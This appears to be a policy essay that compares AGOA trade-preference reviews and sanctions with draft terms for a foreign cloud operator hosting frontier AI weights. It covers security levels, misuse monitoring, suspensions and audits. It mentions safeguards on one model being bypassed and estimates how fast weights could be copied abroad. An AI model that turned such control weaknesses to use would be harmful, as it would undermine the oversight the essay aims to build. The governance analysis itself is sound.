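A security level is also little evidence of whether an operator would hand over the weights if its government asked, which matters a great deal for a state-backed company. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state stealing in secret, and RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. The operator could pass an SL4 audit, which tests its defences, and hand over the weights a month later on a minister's orders.

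Hosting a model puts the methods used to make it at risk, as well as its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to the weights can reveal some of those methods. A rival could then use them in its next model.

### Draft terms for the cloud operator

Here is what a set of safety terms for hosted weights might look like. The time limits are only illustrations.

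| Safety term | Kind of test | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security: SL3 before the weights arrive, or SL4 if states are likely to target the model | Threshold | Independent audit, break-in attempts by hired testers |
| Misuse monitoring: log requests and investigate suspicious ones | Threshold for logging, progress for detection | Share of planted test requests that the operator catches |
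| Incident reporting: tell the provider within 72 hours of discovery | Threshold | Logs compared with reports, unannounced drills |
| Safeguards: no removal, and no retraining without approval | Prohibition | Digital fingerprints of the running files compared with the approved version |
| Onward transfer: no copies of the weights to anyone, no resale of access to unapproved customers | Prohibition | Inventory of copies, records of outgoing traffic, customer list |
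| Evaluator access: admit evaluators to the site, staff and logs at two days' notice | Threshold | Whether the evaluators got in |

Meeting the security level would produce some of this evidence. RAND's SL2 includes tracking copies of the weights across the organisation's network, and SL3 adds frequent checks of the system against an approved baseline.

Misuse monitoring is the one term where AGOA's "continual progress" standard works well. Once the weights are in the operator's data centre, only the operator sees the requests, and it will probably be bad at monitoring them at first. Its staff have to learn to spot a suspicious request among thousands of ordinary ones about blood tests, without sharing patients' details. An operator that catches 40 per cent of the test requests planted among the real ones in its first year and 60 per cent in its second is doing what the provider wants. Logging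 has to be in place from the start, because nobody can investigate a request that left no record.

The incident-reporting condition should treat failure to report an incident as the breach, not the incident itself. If every reported incident counts against the operator at its review, the operator has a reason to keep quiet, and a year without reports could mean either good security or concealment. Drills help evaluators check compliance because they know an incident was staged and can see whether the operator reports it.

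The ban on removing safeguards should likewise cover only what the operator controls. When Amazon's researchers got around the safeguards on Fable 5 in June 2026, no customer had removed anything. An operator that runs the approved safeguards has kept its promise even if someone later finds a way past them. It must not switch them off or retrain the model in a way that weakens them. Retraining could weaken them by accident, for example if a hospital asked for a version better at medical abbreviations, so it should need approval.

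The table has no counterpart to AGOA's conditions on trade barriers and foreign policy. A grantor might well want some, such as a requirement that the operator buy only American chips. Such terms are acceptable, but they belong in a separate list, so that a hospital that loses the service can tell whether its operator was careless with the weights or bought foreign chips.

### Which terms cannot be progress tests

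If an operator with poor security reduces its annual risk of weight theft from 10 per cent in the first year to 8, 6, 4 and then 2 per cent, it makes continual progress and would pass a progress test at every yearly review. Yet the chance of at least one theft over the five years is 1 − (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.96 × 0.98), or about 27 per cent. With a threshold that held the risk to 1 per cent a year from the start, that chance would be about 5 per cent.

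These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. When a country's labour inspections improve from bad to mediocre, workers benefit that year, and a later government can correct much of what is still wrong. But better security in year five can't undo the theft of a model in year one, because nobody can recall the copies. RAND counted at least one case by 2024 in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly.

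The same reasoning applies to onward transfer, which has the same result as theft even though the operator agrees to it. It also applies to removing safeguards, at least where the altered model could leave the operator's facility. Evaluator access has to be a threshold too, because most of the other evidence depends on it. Progress tests suit the remaining work, where a failure does limited damage and people improve with practice, such as spotting misuse, training staff or writing clearer incident reports.

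The threshold need not shut out weak starters, whom AGOA's progress test exists to admit, because an operator can begin without hosted weights. It can keep its API access while it builds up its security, with the provider judging it on progress during that time. It would receive the weights only when it reaches the threshold, so a slow operator would wait longer without putting them at risk.

Under the U.S. Code, the section 104 requirements that count for designation are those in effect on 18 May 2000, the day the act became law. Security terms, however, would soon be useless if they were fixed in this way. RAND expects its lists of controls to need correction, and because its security levels are defined by the attackers they protect against, an operator can drop from SL3 to SL2 without changing anything if criminals get better tools. A contract could name a dated version of the controls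 and give the operator a fixed period to meet each revision.

### Whether anyone can measure compliance

There is good evidence that nobody knows how to measure whether an AI model is safe, so a sceptic will say this precision is misplaced. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers obtain a regulator's approval for frontier models, much as aircraft makers do for new types of plane. The main obstacles it identifies include the lack of a specific and complete list of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready for use, and of reliable experiments to show that a model meets them.

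The usual reply is that an auditor can check security and procedure, such as whether the weights sit on an isolated server, even where safety is hard to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing models in isolation is not enough, because risk also depends on the hardware and on how an organisation makes decisions. It calls for auditors to see internal records and interview staff. The paper is about developers, but a recipient is in some ways easier to audit because it has one finished model on a known set of machines.

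The reply is right but needs two qualifications. First, Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the audited organisation only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so an audit today can catch a careless operator more reliably than a dishonest one. Second, RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An auditor can therefore confirm that the operator has installed the SL4 controls without knowing whether they would work.

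Auditors also risk checking only what is easy to check. *Certified Safe* recounts how an American drug company's laboratory cleared a new liquid medicine in 1937 after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died. An operator with perfect access logs could be running a model that leaves drug allergies out of patient summaries, and checking the six terms would not reveal it. The operator's eligibility should not depend on such errors, since it did not build the model. The provider has to test for them before it offers the model to hospitals.

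## The yearly review, step by step

Every year, the president must review all 49 countries named in the law, including those outside the programme, and report to Congress on each (19 U.S.C. § 2466a). A 2016 executive order delegated most of the procedural work to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), but the president kept the power to end or suspend benefits.

### From the public notice to 1 January

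The review opens with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, inviting comments on whether the countries in the programme meet the conditions. USTR must hold a public hearing within 30 days. It published the notice for 2027 eligibility on 30 June 2026. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, written comments and requests to testify were due by 13 July, the hearing was set for 23 July, and any further comments were due by 30 July. Anyone who learned of the review from the notice, such as a trade union in Lesotho, therefore had 13 days to ask to testify.

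USTR's agenda, *Public Hearing for the Annual Review* (2026), gave twelve witnesses a little over two hours, or about ten minutes each with questions. Officials from five departments joined USTR to hear them. The witnesses included an adviser to the Congolese trade minister, the African Union's ambassador, the chairman of the Amhara Association of America, and representatives of American clothing companies and ethanol exporters. No listed witness represented the government of Rwanda or South Africa, the two countries the president later decided to remove.

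Either government could still have sent written comments or talked to American officials directly, and much of the review happens that way. GAO's *African Growth and Opportunity Act* (2015), a study by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the work behind the hearing. USTR chairs an interagency subcommittee, which had nine members at the time, and seven of them wrote reports on the countries. (One of the seven was USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration has since shut down.) The members discussed each country and tried to agree on a recommendation. When a country was at risk of losing eligibility, American officials could tell its government what to change. They met officials from Swaziland, now Eswatini, over several years about labour rights before the country lost its eligibility in January 2015.

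The subcommittee only makes recommendations, and the president decides. If he determines that a country is not making continual progress, he must end its designation from 1 January of the following year. At least 60 days before that date, he must notify Congress and the country of his decision and the considerations behind it. The last possible day is 2 November, which is when President Trump sent his notices about Rwanda and South Africa. The Congressional Research Service lists termination notices from 2015, 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2023, all dated between 30 October and 2 November. The formal proclamation may come much later; in 2023 it came on 29 December, two months after the notice.

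The law does not specify how detailed the reasons must be. Boechat (2026) reports in *U.S. Administration Drops South Africa & Rwanda from AGOA Trade Program* that the president's letter to his South African counterpart mentioned restrictions on farm imports and intellectual property. That is more detail than USTR gave in its public statement, but still not much for a government that wants to fix the problems.

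### Petitions and out-of-cycle reviews

AGOA has required a yearly review from the start, but Congress added the hearing and the 60 days' notice to the law only in 2015. It added two other provisions that year, both meant to bring in complaints outside the yearly timetable.

USTR's *Establishment of a Petition Process To Review the Eligibility of Countries* (2016) lets any person file a petition at any time about the eligibility of any of the 49 countries. The petition must name the country and the condition at issue, and include the available evidence. USTR normally holds a petition that arrives outside the comment period until the next yearly review. To get an earlier review, the petitioner must point to "exceptional circumstances", which the rule does not define. Officials then have 60 days to consider whether such circumstances exist. If the Trade Representative finds that they do, USTR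 has 30 days to publish a schedule for the review, including a deadline for comments from supporters and opponents. The rule sets no deadline for finishing the review.

The other addition is the out-of-cycle review, which the administration may open at any time, with or without a petition, after consulting Congress. In the same law, Congress ordered the first such review, of South Africa, and gave the president 30 days to begin it. If an out-of-cycle review finds that a country does not meet the requirements, the president must end its designation or withdraw some of its benefits. The 60 days' notice still applies, but the provision does not include the 1 January date, so the change can apparently take effect at any time of year.

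It is unclear whether the petition rule is still in force. It was set to expire on 30 September 2025 "unless extended by statute", and the Code of Federal Regulations still carried that date in February 2026, after Congress had revived AGOA. The rule has probably survived, because the law requires a petition process and sets no end date for that requirement. Still, the rule should be clear enough that a trade union can tell whether it can file a complaint without asking a lawyer.

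### The review that stalled

The review for 2026 began much as usual on 30 May 2025, when USTR published its *Request for Comments and Notice of Public Hearing Concerning the Annual Review* (2025) and set the hearing for 18 July. That was 49 days later, although the law allows only 30. The section that sets this limit has no penalty for missing it.

AGOA then lapsed on 30 September. The 2 November deadline passed, and the president had still announced no result by 10 February 2026, a week after the programme's revival. The Congressional Research Service thinks the decision was probably on hold until Congress renewed the programme. *AGOA changes add to Africa’s rollercoaster ride of US tariffs*, an article from the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, reported soon afterwards that officials were calling the decision imminent. In May, ten months after the hearing, the president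 removed no countries and readmitted Gabon, citing ["actions the Government of Gabon has taken"] in the proclamation that also put the revival into effect.

Countries already in the programme kept their places in the meantime, because a designation continues until the president ends it. Because no notice came by the deadline of 2 November 2025, the yearly procedure could not remove a country on 1 January 2026, and a determination made after New Year would take effect only on 1 January 2027. A government that had broken a condition therefore kept its place for another year, unless the president opened an out-of-cycle review.

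A review of the cloud operator could stall just as easily, for instance if the provider had too few auditors. Letting the approval continue indefinitely would put the weights at risk, but ending it automatically would punish hospitals for a delay they didn't cause. A reasonable compromise would be to extend the approval for 60 days and deliver no new model until the audit is complete. If the audit were still unfinished by then, the hospitals would go back to API access, which requires less trust in the operator.

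### How long a breach can last

Suppose a government breaks one of AGOA's conditions on 3 November 2026. The president can no longer give 60 days' notice before 1 January 2027, so under the yearly cycle the earliest termination date is 1 January 2028, 424 days after the breach. If the breach had come one day earlier and the president had sent the notice that day, the country would have lost its benefits after 60 days.

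For a breach on a random day of the year, the average wait is about 242 days, halfway between those two figures. Most of the delay comes from allowing terminations only on 1 January. If they could take effect on any day, the wait would be just the 60 days' notice.

All this assumes that the president learns of the breach immediately and decides the same day. The delay can be longer if only a local union knows about the breach. Comments for the latest review closed on 30 July 2026, so evidence of a breach on 31 July might not reach officials until the next summer's comments. The country would then keep its benefits until 1 January 2028, 519 days after the breach. Officials could hear about it sooner from an embassy or a newspaper.

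The yearly cycle can take 424 days once the president knows of a breach. An out-of-cycle review could in theory cut that to 60, but only if the administration opened and finished it in a day. With a petition, the steps that have time limits can take 150 days (60 for screening, 30 for publishing the schedule and 60 for notice), plus the time for the review itself. The petition over Rwanda's barriers to used clothing dates from March 2017, according to Africanews (2018). The resulting suspension of clothing benefits took effect about 16 months later, on 31 July 2018, which is longer than the yearly cycle can take.

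Such delays harm workers whose government is breaking its promises, but the grantor can still stop every later shipment from entering duty-free. With hosted weights, the loss may be complete within an afternoon. If the operator's data centre has an unrestricted one-gigabit-per-second connection, somebody can send a full copy of a one-terabyte model abroad in about two and a quarter hours.

### A timetable for the cloud operator

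Not everything about AI access has to move quickly. An audit of a data centre takes weeks, and continuous review would leave the operator's engineers little time to fix what the auditors found. It makes sense to sort the safety terms by how quickly a failure does damage. The time limits below are illustrative.

| When | What the review covers | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Security audit, staff vetting, progress in spotting misuse, laws that let the government demand the weights | Public notice, comments, hearing, written decision, 60 days' notice before service ends |
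| Before each substantially new model | Whether the operator's security is high enough for what the model can do, and whether the safeguards work on its machines | Up to 30 days, with no delivery until approval |
| Within hours | Signs of theft, unapproved copies, disabled safeguards, evaluators turned away at the door | Suspension at once, reasons within 24 hours, hearing within 7 days, automatic end after 14 days unless the panel confirms it |

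The yearly part can follow AGOA closely because institutions change slowly and the changes are often on public record. If the operator's parliament passes a law that lets a minister demand any file from a state-backed company, the provider can read the law, ask how the government means to use it and take the answer into account at the next review. It can also specify which reforms would resolve its concerns, as American officials did with Swaziland. A fixed date lets a careless operator tidy up beforehand, so evaluators should make some visits at other times of year.

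AGOA has no equivalent of a review for each new model, since the benefit of duty-free entry for shirts changes little during the year. The operator's benefit can change completely when the provider replaces one model with the next, and a yearly review in January cannot assess a model released in June. Security at SL3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, may be enough for a model that summarises records well and has little skill at breaking into computers. If its successor can find serious flaws in banking software, foreign intelligence agencies will want the weights, and the same data centre will no longer be secure enough.

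A provider that submits a model for up to 30 days of government testing before release could use that time to check whether each host is ready for it. A change in the model's abilities should trigger the review. A new version number is a poor guide, because a fix to how the model writes dates does not need a hearing, while an update that keeps the same name might make the model much better at cyberattacks. Retraining by the operator should also count as a change.

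### Suspending first and hearing the case afterwards

The June 2026 order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 took effect the day it was issued. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, Anthropic called the order disproportionate, but there was no hearing at which to argue the point, and the government had no deadline to justify the order or drop it.

How sure a provider should be before it suspends the operator depends on the harm each possible mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *H* the harm from waiting for a hearing if it is, and *C* the harm from a needless suspension. Suspending first is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If a theft would do 49 times as much harm as a needless suspension, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 per cent.

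So it can make sense to act on weak evidence, but a provider that does so will usually be wrong. If each alarm has a 2 per cent chance of being genuine, 49 in 50 suspensions would be mistakes, and hospitals would suffer the consequences. The suspension should therefore end automatically unless a panel confirms it. The panel should not be made up of the provider's own staff, who may want to please a government or keep a paying customer.

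The provider can also make each mistake less harmful. A suspension could first block outgoing traffic except for replies to the hospitals, stop all retraining and take away the engineers' administrative access, while leaving the record summaries running. The summaries would stop only if the model itself had become unsafe to use, for example because somebody had tampered with it. This requires a technical way to impose the restrictions on machines that the operator owns.

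Notice needs a similar split. AGOA's 60 days give a factory time to finish its orders and a government time to object. The hospitals could use the same 60 days to arrange another service, but an operator that means to keep the model could use them to copy it. If the provider decides to end hosting, it should therefore secure or remove the weights before it announces the decision, and keep serving the hospitals through its API during the notice period.

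### Who brings the evidence

Under AGOA, officials can draw on reports from several departments as well as the public's comments. A provider of hosted weights has fewer sources and would have to rely on auditors, the operator's own incident reports and anyone else who notices something wrong:

- hospital staff, who may see the model behave differently after an unapproved change,
- the operator's engineers, who know whether the access logs are complete,
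- security researchers, who may find the weights for sale,
- intelligence agencies, which may learn of a theft before the victim does.

All of them should be able to petition for a review, and AGOA's rule is a good starting point. A petition must name a specific condition and include evidence, which would screen out a general complaint that the operator is untrustworthy. The rule allows petitions from parties that stand to gain. The American used-clothing industry filed the used-clothing petition because it wanted its export markets back. A rival cloud company might likewise file against the operator in the hope of winning the hospitals it serves. The rival's motive is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but the rival may also be the only outsider with the skill to spot the problem.

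The rule would need two changes. Petitions about theft or missing safeguards could not wait 60 days for screening, so they should go straight to whoever can order a suspension. The provider would also need to withhold some petitioners' names. USTR publishes petitions and withholds only confidential business information, but an engineer who reports that her manager has copied the weights needs her name kept at least from her employer.

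### Findings that cannot be public

AGOA's process is less open than its public hearing suggests. Anyone who submits confidential business information must also supply a public version and explain why the rest needs protection. The 2016 executive order also preserves the president's authority to withhold information whose disclosure could harm national security or foreign relations. The Congressional Research Service could not find a public notice stating which requirement Eritrea had failed when it lost eligibility in 2004, or which one South Sudan had failed when it lost eligibility in 2015.

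Security findings would make this problem much worse. Suppose the auditors find that one of the operator's backup servers still accepts an old administrator password. Publishing that before the operator fixes it would show thieves where to break in. The provider could instead publish which safety term the operator had failed, how serious the failure was and when the repair was due, then release the details once the server was secure. Hospitals would learn that their service was at risk, but they could not judge whether the finding was fair.

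The operator normally has to see the full finding, because it cannot fix a fault it hasn't been told about. This is difficult when the evidence comes from espionage. If American intelligence has intercepted a message in which a minister asks the operator for the weights, Washington will not show the operator that message, because that would reveal the source. In some immigration cases, British and Canadian courts deal with secret evidence by appointing special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who may see it and challenge it on the affected person's behalf. Special advocates could also be used in a hearing on the operator's suspension. But an advocate generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the person it concerns, so an operator with an innocent explanation for the minister's message might never learn that it needed to give one. Secret evidence may therefore be enough for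 a two-week suspension, but a permanent termination should rest on at least some evidence that the operator has seen and had a chance to answer.

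## Suspension, return and graduation

Until 2015 the only formal sanction under AGOA was to remove a country altogether. That year Congress added a milder one. The president may now "withdraw, suspend, or limit" duty-free treatment for particular goods while the country stays in the programme, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. The law does not define the three verbs. A limit might mean duty-free entry for only the first million shirts a year. Suspension suggests a temporary stop, and withdrawal an open-ended one. All three require the same 60 days' notice as removing a country from the programme.

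The law requires the president to terminate a country's benefits when it fails to comply, unless he finds that a partial sanction would be more effective in getting it to comply, in which case he may choose one. The seriousness of the breach is not part of this test, so a country can keep most of its benefits after a grave breach or lose all of them over a minor one.

AGOA has no formal warning. The U.S. Senate's *AGOA Renewal and Improvement Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that Congress never passed, would have added one. The president could have sent a beneficiary country's government a letter setting out his concerns and warning that it might lose benefits at the next review if it did nothing. He could also have taken no action, provided he explained why to Congress.

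A country terminated from AGOA can still export to the United States. allAfrica's *Turning the Threat of Agoa Withdrawal Into an Opportunity for Trade Diversification* (2026) notes that Rwandan goods will still enter the United States after January, but may have to pay ordinary duties. A clothing factory can respond by cutting its price or looking for another buyer. If a provider cuts off the cloud operator, the hospitals get no summaries from that model at any price. Termination is therefore a much harsher sanction for AI access than it is under AGOA, which makes the milder sanctions more important.

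### The used-clothing case

The clearest example of a partial suspension arose from a dispute over second-hand clothes. In March 2016 the East African Community, a regional bloc, decided to phase in a ban on imports of used clothing and footwear. A year later the Secondary Materials and Recycled Textiles Association, an American trade group, petitioned for a review of four members of the bloc: Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The association, whose industry had money at stake, estimated that the ban would affect 40,000 American jobs in collecting, processing and distributing used clothes, and tens of thousands more in East Africa's second-hand trade.

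In June 2017, USTR opened a review of Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda with its *Request for Comments and Notice of Public Hearing Concerning an Out-of-Cycle Review*. USTR left out Kenya, which had agreed to reverse its tariff increases from 1 July and not to ban used clothing by other means. Officials from the three governments under review testified in Washington on 13 July. During the review, Tanzania and Uganda made commitments similar to Kenya's.

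Rwanda kept its tariffs, which it had raised by more than 1,000 per cent. In March 2018 the president announced that he would suspend duty-free treatment for Rwandan clothing but leave the country's other benefits in place. According to USTR's *President Trump Determines Trade Preference Program Eligibility For Rwanda, Tanzania, And Uganda* (2018), he preferred suspension to termination because it would allow talks to continue. The suspension took effect four months later, about twice the notice the law requires. USTR's *President Donald J. Trump Upholds AGOA Trade Preference Eligibility Criteria with Rwanda* (2018) called it "measured and proportional". The suspension covered goods worth $1.5 million in 2017, about 3 per cent of what Rwanda sold to the United States.

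Three of the four governments gave way while full removal from AGOA was still possible. The fourth, Rwanda, then faced a sanction small enough to absorb. At a tariff of 16 per cent, the duty on $1.5 million of clothing would be $240,000 a year. Rwanda's government decided to cover the cost for its exporters, according to a news item on AGOA.info's *Presidential Proclamation regarding Rwanda's AGOA eligibility*. Boechat reports that the suspension was still in force in November 2026, more than eight years after a US official said he hoped it would be temporary.

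Rwanda's coming removal from the whole programme involves more than the original dispute. Washington has also raised concerns about human rights, political pluralism and workers' rights, and some experts link the decision to Rwanda's alleged support for rebels in eastern Congo. A partial suspension with no end date and no planned next step can apparently continue until something else supersedes it.

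### Who has left and who has come back

Counts of removals vary with their date. AGOA.info's *Eligibility Process and Economic Development in Sub-Saharan Africa*, which covers the period to about January 2015, reports that 13 countries lost eligibility and seven regained it. *Uncertainty in Preferential Trade Agreements*, a World Bank working paper by Edjigu, Hakobyan and Kassa (2023), reports that 16 lost it, excluding one that graduated. The Congressional Research Service listed 11 countries that were out of AGOA in August 2026 because of a breach.

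By November 2026, 19 countries had lost eligibility for breaking a condition, based on these lists and later news. Twelve of them have returned at least once.

| Country | Time out of the programme | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Dec 2003 to Dec 2016; since 2024 | Market economy and democracy; later human rights, workers' rights and rule of law |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Jan 2005 to Oct 2011 | Undemocratic change of government |
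| Mauritania | 2006 to 2007; 2009 to 2010; 2019 to 2024 | Coup in 2006; – for the later two |
| Guinea | Dec 2009 to June 2014; since 2022 | Coups |
| Niger | Dec 2009 to Oct 2011; since 2024 | Rule of law |
| Madagascar | Jan 2010 to June 2014 | Coup |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | Jan 2011 to Jan 2021 | Human rights abuses |
| Guinea-Bissau | Jan 2013 to Dec 2014 | – |
| Mali | 2013; since 2022 | – in 2013; later human rights and rule of law |
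| Gambia | Jan 2015 to Dec 2017 | – |
| Eswatini | Jan 2015 to Jan 2018 | Workers' rights |
| Gabon | Jan 2024 to Jan 2026 | Unconstitutional change of government |

A dash marks a removal for which these lists give no reason. Two of the dates are doubtful. The text of the World Bank paper gives 2011 as the year Guinea returned, but the paper's table gives 2014. The text also describes Congo as still excluded in 2023, although the table lists its return in 2021. The table must be right about Congo, which was the second-largest user of AGOA in 2025.

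The other seven countries have never regained eligibility. Eritrea lost it in 2004 and South Sudan in 2015. Burundi lost it in 2016 over the rule of law, Cameroon in 2020 and Ethiopia in 2022 over human rights, Burkina Faso in 2023 after a coup, and Uganda in 2024 after passing a harsh anti-gay law.

Fourteen exclusions have ended, after a median of about three years. The median understates how long a removed country should expect to wait, because it leaves out countries still excluded, such as Eritrea. Five of the twelve countries that regained eligibility have since lost it again, Mauritania twice.

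The reasons for a country's return are often unclear. WTTL Online attributes Mauritania's return in 2024 to progress on workers' rights. The Federal Register's *Proclamation 11030* (2026) readmitted Gabon in May 2026, backdated to 1 January, on the basis of unspecified "actions". USTR promised Ethiopia, Mali and Guinea "clear benchmarks" for return in *U.S. Terminates AGOA Trade Preference Program for Ethiopia, Mali and Guinea* (2022), but none had returned by August 2026. Benchmarks do little if a government does not want to meet them, and a military government may have to give up power to do so. Gumede and Imray report that after the announcement about South Africa, Richard Neal, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles trade, asked the administration to explain clearly how the country could return.

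### A scale of sanctions for the cloud operator

A provider can reduce access to a model in more ways than the president can reduce access to a market. The table lists the sanctions from mildest to most severe for the operator. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on the customer's own data.

| Sanction | A breach it would suit | Effect on the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Lower usage limits | The operator has too few staff to investigate suspicious requests | Delays, unless other customers lose capacity first |
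| Loss of the most dangerous capabilities | The operator resold access to unapproved customers | Little or none |
| Loss of fine-tuning | The operator retrained the model without approval | No new versions for particular specialities |
| No new models | Security has fallen below what the next model needs | Summaries stay as good as they are now |
| Full cut-off | The operator copied the weights or keeps turning evaluators away | No summaries without a replacement |

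A lower usage limit can solve a monitoring problem directly. Suppose the operator handles 100,000 requests a day and its software flags 1 per cent of them as suspicious. If its staff can investigate only 600 of the 1,000 flagged requests, a limit of 60,000 requests a day would let them investigate every flagged request. The operator could get the limit lifted by hiring more investigators. To protect the hospitals' access, the provider could cut the ministries' translation work first.

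The order of severity is different for the hospitals. They have no use for a model's ability to find flaws in banking software, so they would hardly notice its loss, whereas a lower usage limit could slow down a busy emergency department. The provider should therefore often remove dangerous capabilities before it restricts the number of requests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 suggest that a provider can offer a restricted version without building a new model. (If the operator needs only record summaries and translation, it is fair to ask why it had the unrestricted version.)

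AGOA's test for a partial sanction would be incomplete here. Suspending duty-free treatment for Rwandan shirts does not itself lower a Rwandan tariff, so it works only if it persuades the government to act. Removing a dangerous capability makes misuse harder immediately, even if the operator never reforms. The provider should first identify which sanctions would contain the danger, then choose the one most likely to get the fault repaired with tolerable harm to the hospitals. Unlike termination under AGOA, full cut-off should not be the default, and the provider should have to show why a milder sanction would not be enough.

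Fees would make a poor sanction because a state-backed company can pass a higher price on to its government, much as Rwanda's exporters did with their duties. Each sanction needs a deadline, perhaps 90 days away, by which the provider must lift it, renew it with written reasons or replace it with a stronger one. Otherwise both the operator and the provider may get used to it.

Once the weights are in the operator's data centre, the provider can still refuse to deliver the next model, but the other sanctions depend on the operator's cooperation or on technical controls installed beforehand. An operator content with its current model might not care much about missing the next one.

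### Conditions for return

The Senate bill would have required the president to send Congress a report within 15 days of notifying a country that it had failed the review. The report, which could be classified, would have explained what the country could do to regain its benefits. The president would also have had to analyse the likely economic and political effects of the sanction. The operator should receive a similar report with the notice of suspension.

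The conditions for restoring access should be more or less demanding depending on the kind of failure. If the operator's access logs were incomplete, it could repair them, pass an audit and regain full access within weeks. If its engineers switched off a safeguard to make the model faster, the provider might also want new controls over who can change the system. If its managers gave a copy of the weights to a ministry, no repair would undo that, and a promise not to do it again would offer little assurance. The provider might then offer API access for two years and consider letting the operator host the model again only after a change of management and a law protecting the operator from government demands for the weights.

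The conditions should be things the operator can do, such as dismissing a manager or admitting evaluators. The operator cannot repeal a law, so if a law is the obstacle, the notice should also be addressed to the government so that the hospitals know who has to act.

AGOA restores a country's full benefits in one step. Since five of twelve returning countries lost their eligibility again, a provider would be wise to return access in stages, beginning with the existing model over the API. New models and fine-tuning could follow after a clean audit, and hosted weights could come last. The dates and tests for each stage need to be written in advance, or the provider could keep finding reasons to delay the last one.

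### Protection for the hospitals

Under AGOA, workers in a clothing factory can lose their jobs because their government jailed its opponents. The law gives them no compensation and no separate way to stay in the programme. The hospitals would also not be to blame for the operator's failings, and patients could be harmed if summaries disappeared during a night shift.

The best protection is probably a clause that lets the provider serve the hospitals directly when it suspends the operator. Both the clause and legal permission to send patient records abroad in an emergency have to be in place beforehand. Some hospitals may refuse, since keeping those records in the country was one of the operator's reasons for hosting the model. Those hospitals could keep a smaller model on their own computers, already tested on their records, or go back to having staff write the summaries. In the second case,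 staff would need to practise writing them now and then, because after three years of relying on a model they may be out of practice.

If a suspension does the hospitals no harm, they will have little reason to press the operator or its government to fix the problem. The operator would still suffer if the provider served the hospitals directly, because it would lose their fees and might lose them as customers. But direct service would also give the provider a financial reason to find breaches. An independent account could hold the fees, minus the provider's costs, until a panel had decided whether the suspension was justified.

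### How graduation differs from punishment

A country can also leave AGOA by becoming too rich, as Equatorial Guinea did in January 2011 and Seychelles in January 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service. The GSP statute, in the copy on CustomsMobile, covers "mandatory graduation" in a separate subsection from withdrawal and suspension.

A Seychelles fish exporter may not notice whether its country has graduated or broken a condition, because the duty is the same. The difference is considerable for the government, which has not been accused of anything if the country graduates. Graduation depends on an income figure, which leaves much less room for argument than "continual progress" does. The government also gets more time, as the notices for both countries came out in 2009 and 2015, more than a year before their benefits ended. However, a graduated country cannot offer reforms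 in exchange for readmission, and would have to become poorer to qualify again.

Graduation can still come too abruptly. The Senate bill would have graduated a country only after the World Bank had classed it as high-income for five years in a row. The president could then have kept the country in the programme for up to five more years while it negotiated a free trade agreement with the United States.

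### Three meanings of graduation for AI

For the cloud operator, graduation might mean that its model is no longer at the frontier. Two years after delivery, anyone may be able to download an equally capable model, and strict rules for guarding the operator's copy would then protect very little. The provider should base this decision on tests rather than the model's age, because an old model that is still unusually good at breaking into computers is as dangerous to lose as ever. If the tests show that freely available models can do the same things, the security terms can end. The hospitals would need rules on patient privacy and errors in summaries whether or not the model is at the frontier.

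Graduation might also mean longer intervals between reviews, though this is really a reward within the programme, since the conditions would stay in force. The Senate bill would have moved every country to a review at least every two years, whatever its record, to give businesses more certainty. A provider could offer the same to an operator with a good record, but a few years without a theft are weak evidence that an operator is careful. Suppose a careless operator has a 10 per cent chance of losing the weights in any year and a careful one has a 1 per cent chance. The careless operator still has a 73 per cent chance of getting through three years without a theft, compared with 97 per cent for the careful one. If the provider began by thinking the two equally likely, three clean years should lower its estimate that the operator is careless only from 50 to 43 per cent. Results from audits,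 staged incidents and planted test requests are better evidence because there are many more of them. Even an operator that did well on all of these should keep getting surprise visits and a fresh review before each more capable model.

The closest equivalent to graduating from AGOA is a recipient no longer needing access because it can build its own frontier model. Seychelles posed no new danger to the United States when it grew richer, but a country that learns to train frontier models can make systems with the same dangerous abilities as the provider's, without the provider's safeguards or evaluators. Until then, the country may have kept the safety terms because it wanted the next model. Once it can make its own, the grantor loses most of the influence it had from threatening to withhold one, just as the risk grows. The access itself may have helped the country reach that point, through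 distillation or through what the hosted weights revealed about how the developer made them.

The operator is far from this point, since running a model for hospitals takes far less computing power and expertise than training one. Its government might reach it sooner with help from another country. A grantor that waits until then will have little left to offer, so it should negotiate earlier, as the Senate bill would have allowed with free trade agreements. While the operator still wants new models, the provider could require it to report any training run above a set amount of computing power. The two governments could meanwhile agree on rules that bind developers in both countries, including the American companies, because a government about to have its own frontier laboratory is unlikely to accept safety terms that apply only to itself.

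## What losing access costs and whether it changes conduct

Presidents have removed 19 countries from AGOA for breaking a condition, so economists can estimate what the access was worth. In a study published in an economics journal in 2025, Edjigu and colleagues looked at US imports of each product from each AGOA country between 2001 and 2020, when 14 countries lost eligibility. They found that removal cut a country's exports of eligible products to the United States by 39 per cent on average.

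### Separating the lost preference from other causes

A country often loses eligibility because of a coup or a war, either of which can damage exports on its own. Comparing exports before and after removal can therefore mislead. Niger's exports to the United States were 75 per cent lower by the second year of its removal, but only 0.1 per cent of those exports had used AGOA, so something else must explain nearly all of the fall.

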